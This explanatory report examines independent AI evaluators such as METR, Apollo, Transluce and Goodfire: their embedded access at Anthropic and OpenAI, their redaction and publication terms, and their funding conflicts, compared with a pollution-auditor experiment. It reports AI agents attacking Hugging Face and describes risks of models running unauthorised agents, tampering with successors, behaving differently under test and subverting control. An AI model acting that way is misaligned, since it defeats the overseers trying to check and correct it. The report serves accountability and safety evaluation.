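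The appointment means that Christiano helps oversee the foundation that controls a company METR now assesses. METR began as a project of the charity he founded. He is unlikely to gain financially from a favourable METR report, and a director who has tested models himself is more likely to understand a worrying report. Still, METR's staff would be judging decisions that Christiano may have approved.

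### Skill, trust and old loyalties

The strongest reason to hire former insiders is that those who have prepared a model for release know which tests the developer probably ran, which records it keeps and where staff might have cut corners. Beth Barnes, for example, had checked models at OpenAI before she started METR's predecessor. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge that auditing requires, and that developers often hire them away with high pay.

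Brundage suggests mixed teams, with people from an accounting firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. This would reduce the need for insiders without excluding them. A former employee could explain how the developer works, and colleagues who never worked there could challenge an overly generous reading of the evidence.

Shared history may also make a developer more willing to grant an evaluator access. But the public needs its own reasons to trust the evaluator, since a company might feel comfortable with a former colleague precisely because it expects no surprises.

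A former employee may have friends at the company, hope to return, or still own its shares. If the founder of an evaluator holds $2 million of a former employer's shares, and a damaging report would reduce the company's value by 5%, publishing it would cost the founder $100,000. Selling the shares or staying out of that evaluation would remove the financial conflict, but rules can't stop the founder from caring about former colleagues.

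Old ties don't always make people lenient, however. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the company's assessor programme unacceptable. SaferAI rates how well developers manage risk. According to the commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its ratings method. Anthropic consistently comes first in the ratings, but SaferAI has downgraded it three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The downgrades make simple favouritism unlikely, but a method that an Anthropic employee helped shape might still reward what Anthropic already does well.

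### The safeguards they publish

AVERI takes no cash from developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), though Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. No single donor provides most of its money. It accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, provided they are not executives, whereas METR refuses money from such companies' employees. Brundage defends this by saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true of people who choose to fund an auditing institute, but many of them probably also own shares in their employers. Outsiders can't check, because Brundage's list of funders doesn't name them.

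Transluce has a published policy on independence and transparency. It also promised to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI according to AEF-1, and to report which access requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before they start. OpenAI has more reason to look for ties to its competitors than for loyalty to OpenAI, so Transluce would have to check for such loyalty itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it assessed.

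As a PBC, Goodfire has an added duty to consider the public, but this does little to help the public check on the company. If Goodfire is a Delaware corporation, it must report regularly on its public benefit to its shareholders, including Anthropic, but not to the public.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose head sits on METR's board, has a stricter rule than any of these. In *We are committed to transparency*, it limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of annual revenue. Irregular could hardly adopt that limit, because testing models for developers is central to its business. Irregular and Goodfire could more easily state in each report whether any of their staff or shareholders have a stake in the developer or its competitors.

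## 2026: Evaluators begin to work inside AI developers

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they could examine training records and internal tests as well as finished models. Members of these teams, called embedded evaluators, keep their own employer but use the developer's systems, usually at its offices, and see some of what the developer's researchers see. OpenAI reached agreements with two charities and two public benefit corporations (PBCs) in the same month, so comparing their terms is a good way to check whether a charity gets deeper access than a company.

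### Why a finished model was not enough

Outside evaluators used to receive a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy that the developer intends to release, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of testing only that copy. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by running unauthorised agents or tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff react to a warning. Models can also recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

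Apollo's example was an attack that summer by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before there was a final checkpoint to test. The example is a strong argument against relying on release tests alone. It is a weaker argument for embedding evaluators inside developers, because OpenAI's own researchers had more access than any evaluator would get and did not prevent the attack.

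A day later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly, much as auditors do in other industries. A claim such as "training did not reward the model for undermining oversight" is definite enough to test, but if the developer writes the claims, it can leave out the awkward ones.

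Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, doubted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there was much to verify yet. Cotra thought developers' claims were too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's claims covered all the important questions. Cotra wanted investigators to form their own hypotheses, look for evidence as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and readers could tell a competent evaluator from a lenient one. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, could also help set standards.

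Cotra's approach is better for finding problems that a developer has not thought of, while Apollo's makes it easier to see when a developer's assurances have failed. Both require an evaluator to publish findings the developer may dislike, and earlier contracts made that difficult.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of those contracts. Evaluators needed written approval to publish their work. The information they had to keep confidential included the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself, so an evaluator could not freely explain how its contract limited its report. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It had given evaluators fairly deep access to GPT-5, including early checkpoints. Some could also use versions without safety measures or see the model's chain of thought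 (its written reasoning). By 2025, restrictions on publishing were thus as much of an obstacle as access to the models.

### How METR's Frontier Risk Report worked

In its November 2025 progress report, METR said it planned to assess regularly whether the AI industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. It recruited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

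According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies each gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report covering all four.

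The companies had no right to approve that report. METR notified them by sending a draft a week before it planned to publish, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Some of its earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval.

The pilot assessed whole companies instead of single models. For risks from misaligned AI, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a company much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. METR also said its broader access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

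The work required METR to protect confidential information belonging to four competing developers at once. Under the rules METR published in February, each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating a model may see its outputs. These rules reduce the risk of a leak, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can check an evaluation.

METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers know that four companies finished but can't tell whether others started and then left, perhaps because of poor results. METR also had to write each private report knowing that the company could still leave.

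The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It cut some interesting supporting details without saying where.

METR also admitted that its need to work well with the companies had affected the design of the pilot and some of its judgements. It had set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it had tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions.

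Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary editing, but the high bar for disputing redactions is more worrying because readers can't judge what has been removed. One reader replied that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which seems right for a voluntary pilot. METR's legal form meant it had no shareholders to please, but did not protect it from this pressure, because it still needed the companies to return for the next assessment, which it tentatively planned for late 2026.

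### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun with METR. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it might help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

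The team has six members. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace. Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, reports that the six have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

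Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, which according to Sizov include customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the examiners' access but not their authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. Bank examiners can order a bank to change its practices and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR can only publish.

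Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. This criticism is fair if METR is held to an auditor's duties. It matters less if METR's main job is to give the public information it would otherwise not have, since even an evaluator with friends at Anthropic can do that if it publishes its evidence.

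### What METR could publish

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was conducted under the older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR did make small changes to the wording and method after receiving Anthropic's comments. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they knew few secrets that Anthropic might want to protect.

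METR's next major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more evidence. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

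This explanation is plausible, because a competitor would want to know which uses of AI make Anthropic's research faster. But the public needs the same information to judge how close the company is to automating that research. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

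Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The two parties may have agreed on separate terms for this assessment. If they did not, the categories were much broader in practice than the announcement implied.

By Cotra's standard, the report was only a partial success. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

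METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly, despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR's right to comment on redactions is useful even when METR agrees with the developer, because it gives readers who can't see the text a second opinion on why it was removed. In March, METR examined five redactions in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that disclosing the material would have disadvantaged Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also corrected some of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. For example, Anthropic had justified one as protecting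 intellectual property when the passage was only commercially sensitive.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's promise of employee-like access. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to study and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Computer security researchers commonly give companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. There is less reason to delay a finding that staff ignored a warning, because publishing it would not help an attacker.

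On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays, but the assessors otherwise publish independently.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, which is about two years of work for one person. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says they will investigate whether models try to subvert efforts to control them or their successors. Mowshowitz lists the four claims that Apollo will test:

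- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to the training, and access to researchers who can explain them. Testing only the final checkpoint does not provide this kind of evidence. Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

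The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo could look for records of the test. If it found none, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report this and explain how the refusal limited the conclusions.

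The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also makes Apollo's work harder because staff who know about a problem may not have documents to prove it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that when an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee who wants to stay anonymous would probably not approach Apollo.

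METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed, and it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

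Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests of alignment. According to its announcement, Transluce gets access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought, many transcripts from training and testing, and safety documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to employee-level access.

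Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will learn only about models it can already use. This restriction is serious because one of the main arguments for embedding is that a model may be dangerous before its release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee oversees the company and could demand changes, but it belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so it can't give outsiders an independent check.

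The table compares the five arrangements. The developer can end any of them, because no law requires it to admit evaluators and it controls the access they need. A contract could make early withdrawal a breach, but the training run an evaluator wanted to examine would be over long before the evaluator won a lawsuit.

| Assessor | Legal form | Scope | Publication right | Developer's redaction right | Who can end it |
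|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Charity | Models, safety practices and incidents | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories agreed in advance; METR may criticise their use | Anthropic, by withdrawing access |
| METR at OpenAI | Charity | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, but OpenAI may request a delay | Confidential information | OpenAI, by withdrawing access |
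| Apollo at OpenAI | PBC | Four claims about subversion | Two public reports; employees' statements need confirmation | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | OpenAI; otherwise it lapses after four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Charity | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Editorial control, but nothing on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI; otherwise it lapses after six weeks |
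| Goodfire at OpenAI | PBC | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Some findings, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience | Confidential information | OpenAI, by withdrawing access |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers thought the assessments were too limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that their scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Slack messages might too, since people write things to colleagues that they would leave out of a formal document.

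Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired Korbak and two other employees who worked on safety. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retreat from quietly. Transluce's description of its access supports this criticism, though Korbak may have a grievance over the firing.

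OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not already approved. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and that it did not mention Altman's broader promise. He still welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them.

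The agreements fall short of Altman's promise but improve on OpenAI's contracts from a year earlier, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing and to keep the terms secret. Apollo and Transluce have now described many of their terms publicly and can tell readers when a redaction weakens a conclusion. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights. OpenAI can still withhold information, but these rights make it harder to hide something important without anyone noticing.

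### Does access follow legal form?

METR provides the clearest evidence that an evaluator's legal form does not determine how much access it gets. In the same autumn, the charity got employee-like access at Anthropic but access to only one training run at OpenAI. Its legal form was the same in both cases, so the developers' own choices must account for most of the difference.

The comparison within OpenAI's programme supports the same conclusion. Apollo, a company with investors, has a longer pilot than Transluce, a charity, and can publish findings about how models behave during internal use. Anthropic also works with both kinds of evaluator, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting firm.

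Previous work with the developer may matter more. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to study how training affects scheming, and METR had spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. A developer learns from such projects whether an evaluator can keep secrets and understand its systems, and whether it is easy to deal with. Being easy to deal with is a less reassuring reason to invite an evaluator back.

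An evaluator's legal form can still affect its access, because it determines whether a developer can own shares in it. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which might therefore have trouble meeting that standard. METR and Transluce have no shares, so they can't have this problem. The operational requirement is harder for any evaluator to meet. METR's team, for example, works at Anthropic on equipment that Anthropic provides.

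### The state institutes in the same months

The two developers named neither the British nor the American institute among their embedded evaluators. In 2025 the institutes' position had been much like that of private evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that year that it worked with both institutes and with private evaluators, and that its outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 and the versions it was considering for release.

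By autumn 2026, the American centre's agreements with developers and the president's order on hacking both provided for access to models around the time of their release. Apollo and METR were meanwhile gaining access to training records, which neither arrangement is known to provide. Geoffrey Irving of the British institute had already said that some necessary experiments were possible only inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this kind of inside access to private organisations first.

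Developers may have less to fear from private evaluators than from government ones. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't restrict Anthropic's exports or bar the Pentagon's suppliers from using Anthropic's models, as the US government had shown it was willing to do. Officials who found a problem while working inside the company might feel obliged to act on it.

The British institute had less access but still found weaknesses in both developers' models that summer, though the American centre had largely stopped publishing. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. State institutes can also draw on classified knowledge of weapons, which evaluators won't get by working inside Anthropic.

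Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners would be accurate only if a government passed a law that let its own evaluators work inside a developer and stopped the developer from removing them. The House committee's bill for the American centre would not do this, because the duties it covers rely on voluntary agreements.

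## Who pays the evaluator, and whether it matters

OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the work Transluce does inside OpenAI. METR takes no money from AI companies, whereas Apollo Research generally asks the developers it evaluates to pay a market price. Whether payment makes findings less trustworthy is an old question in accounting and credit rating, where companies often choose and pay the firms that judge them. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on this with AI evaluators, but economists have run one with pollution auditors.

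### METR's donors and free tokens

METR relies mostly on donations. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. In October 2024 the project raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That was roughly twice what METR spent that year. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

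METR's other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also lists Britain's AI Security Institute, a state evaluator, among its funders. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office to advise on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

METR does accept free tokens, which let it use the companies' models without charge. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer could disrupt much of METR's other work by withdrawing them. METR calls the tokens "significant" but does not give their value. After its recent fundraising, it could probably afford to buy many of them, but it would still need the developer's agreement to access an unreleased model.

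METR's rule on gifts from developers' employees has become stricter. In an earlier appeal for donations, it wrote that it was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. It needed the money to compete with AI companies for researchers, and it described the gifts as an example of its "conflicting incentives".

The limit of one half was generous. Auditing rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in which Miles Brundage and others proposed their assurance levels. Many employees who give separately have less leverage than a single client, but they probably own shares in the same few companies.

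METR now refuses any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?* page. This wording also seems to rule out an employee's gift through a charitable fund. METR doesn't date the change, but made it in 2026 at the latest, since the same page lists that year's Frontier Risk Report among METR's achievements. The published rule does not mention investors or former employees, who may own as many shares as current employees.

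### Apollo's case for charging

Apollo Research published its norms on 26 November 2025, while it was still a nonprofit. It argued that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work" and said that it generally asks for fair market value, at least until the field develops better ways of paying for evaluations. As safeguards, it takes no funding besides fees from the organisations it evaluates, and those fees cannot depend on its findings. It also keeps staff off evaluations in which they have a financial interest and turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

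The rule on fees prevents a developer from paying extra for a good result, but the developer can still reward a lenient report with another contract. Apollo's safeguards also don't limit how much of its income can come from one developer, whereas FAR.AI limits the share from all for-profit AI developers combined to 10%. Most of the evaluations Apollo has listed since becoming a company were for OpenAI, so most of its evaluation income may come from OpenAI too. Sales of Watcher, its monitoring software, could make Apollo less dependent on OpenAI, but selling a product creates other conflicts.

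Evaluators have good reasons to charge for their work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the whole evaluation field. METR's $71 million suggests that a famous evaluator can do well from donations, but a new one could hardly count on doing the same. Free evaluations also mean that donors subsidise some of the world's richest companies.

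SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding. With enough reports, readers could compare the funded and unfunded assessments, although any difference might arise because SecureBio charges for some kinds of work and not others.

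### The argument against payment

The usual argument against letting developers pay has three premises:

1. The developer chooses its evaluator.
2. The evaluator wants repeat work.
3. Harsh findings make repeat work less likely.

If all three are true, the evaluator has a reason to soften its findings. Even honest staff who want to keep a client may give it the benefit of the doubt.

The claim that evaluators lose work by reporting harsh findings is the hardest to check, since a developer need not explain why it didn't renew a contract. Credit rating provides some evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have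 more business at stake, as one would expect if the claim were true.

There is less evidence from AI, and it is more mixed. Apollo apparently evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 for Anthropic in the same year as its harsh report on Claude Opus 4, so at least one awkward finding did not end the relationship. A single case can't show how often evaluators hold back criticism for fear of losing a client.

An unpaid evaluator faces much of the same pressure as a paid one if it needs continued access. The developer chooses whom to admit, so an evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be given access to the next model. METR acknowledged this kind of pressure after its unpaid pilot with four developers.

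Losing a developer does cost an evaluator more if the developer was paying it. A donor-funded evaluator that loses access can still pay its staff and study released models, whereas one that loses its main client may have to dismiss people. Brundage and his co-authors estimate that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing one such contract by 20 percentage points, it would reduce the evaluator's expected income by $60,000 to $120,000. An evaluator with 15 staff and two clients could not ignore that sum, though METR could.

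Donors can also exert pressure, usually in the opposite direction. Someone who donates because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by an alarming report than by a reassuring one, and METR wants its donors to give again. It helps to have many donors with different views and to publish enough evidence for readers to check alarming claims.

A state institute does not need fees, and no developer can put it out of business. But ministers choose its leaders, budget and remit, and it could lose their support if a finding embarrasses them or a company they want to attract. The American centre was reportedly ordered to stop publishing, which shows how directly politicians can act on such concerns. As long as testing is voluntary, a state institute also needs developers to cooperate. Still, the British institute has published weaknesses in leading models, so these pressures don't always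 prevail.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. It also barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could take away the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

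Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. They randomly selected about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for the reform. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' also earned more.

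Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at some unreformed plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' accuracy under both systems.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
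| The same, according to the engineers' repeat readings | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means 75% to 100% of the limit. Auditors in the ordinary system found 7% of plants above the limit for particulates (fine dust and droplets in the air), whereas the engineers found 59% above it. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

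Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system. This is the most useful result for judging other kinds of evaluator, because it means the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, and the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the trial.

Pollution at the reformed plants was also lower, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because the worst polluters had cut back. The size of this effect is uncertain, since it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

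The trial can't show how much each part of the reform contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part mattered, but the researchers introduced it for every reformed plant at once. They also thought the parts depended on each other. For example, without repeat readings an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe.

### What carries over to AI

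The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that a client's power to choose and pay its auditor can corrupt reports, and that certificates and written penalties may not prevent this. The effect is probably not the same size for AI evaluators. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have sold invented numbers. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators fabricate results, and they have published unflattering findings about companies they work with.

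The low price of the audits is a warning for AI too, because an evaluator that charges less than a proper test costs must cover the difference from elsewhere or test less. This supports Apollo's case for fair pay, as long as someone also checks the work, because higher fees alone would give an evaluator more to lose by upsetting its client.

Repeat readings would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second team can measure the dust in a chimney with the same equipment, and a second AI evaluator could likewise rerun a fixed set of questions on the same saved model. But whether a model would try to undermine its overseers is a matter of judgement, and two honest teams might disagree. The developer would also have to give the second team access to the model.

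Random assignment works only if there are enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. AI evaluation is much more specialised, so a lottery that sent Apollo to test for biological weapons and SecureBio to test for deception would waste both teams' skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and an evaluator would surely need time to learn a frontier developer's training methods.

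The legal setting is also different. Gujarat's factories had to submit audits, although about 30% did not in a given year, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. It usually reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, and those were the plants that reduced their pollution. Most AI developers face no equivalent penalty for a bad evaluation, so more honest reports might improve public knowledge without changing what developers do, unless bad publicity is enough to influence them.

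### Recent research on AI auditors

Two studies from 2026 examine the independence of AI auditors, but neither tests whether payment changes the auditors' findings. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of AI components built into larger systems. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, and more than half of the documents did not clearly identify the auditor. However, over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence of what researchers design than of what companies do.

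*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is for a company reviewing itself, the second for a separate team under the same managers, and the third for an outside organisation that the company pays, which is how most outside audits of algorithms work. For the highest grade, someone other than the company must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access. Apollo's usual arrangement fits the third grade. METR gets its money from elsewhere, as the highest grade requires, but still relies on developers to grant it access.

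The paper also asks whether the auditor and the company share technology that could fail in the same way. Suppose the company's own checks miss a fault with probability *p*, an AI system used by the auditor misses it with probability *q*, and the correlation between the two misses is *ρ*. By the standard formula for correlated events, both miss it with probability

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

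If each misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%.

A second reason to ask about free tokens is that an evaluator using one of a developer's models to look for faults in another may miss the faults that the first model misses, even if the evaluator has no financial conflict. Paying for the tokens would not help, but checking the results with a competitor's model might.

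### Proposed remedies

Publishing a conflict-of-interest policy is the easiest remedy, and evaluators can do it without anyone's permission. SecureBio discloses its funding in each report, which is more useful than a general policy because readers learn whether the company being tested paid for that report. Brundage and his co-authors also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit. They would let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors, since banning them could leave too few experts.

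But disclosure does not remove the incentive. Everyone involved in Gujarat's audits already knew they were unreliable, so the regulator barely read them. If readers of AI evaluations reacted the same way, honest evaluators would lose influence along with lenient ones.

Accreditation would set minimum standards of skill and independence, and could keep out companies that sell easy passes. But Gujarat's auditors were accredited and had to rotate between plants, so an AI scheme with only those requirements might achieve little. An accrediting body would also need to inspect finished work. At the third of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can examine the audit itself. Such oversight is probably the closest practical substitute for the engineers' repeat visits.

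Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. On the 2025 figures they use, each company would owe about $10 million to $50 million. The lower figure is more than METR spent in 2024 and would pay for at least 16 audits at the lowest assurance level.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The weak point is that Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, developers could threaten to stop paying when the fund chose evaluators they disliked. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would require a law.

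Brundage and his co-authors consider several other sources of money, including regulators, insurers and businesses that use AI in high-risk work. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. At their third assurance level, however, they require someone other than the audited company to pay. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. METR, Apollo and SecureBio still rely on donations, clients' fees or both.

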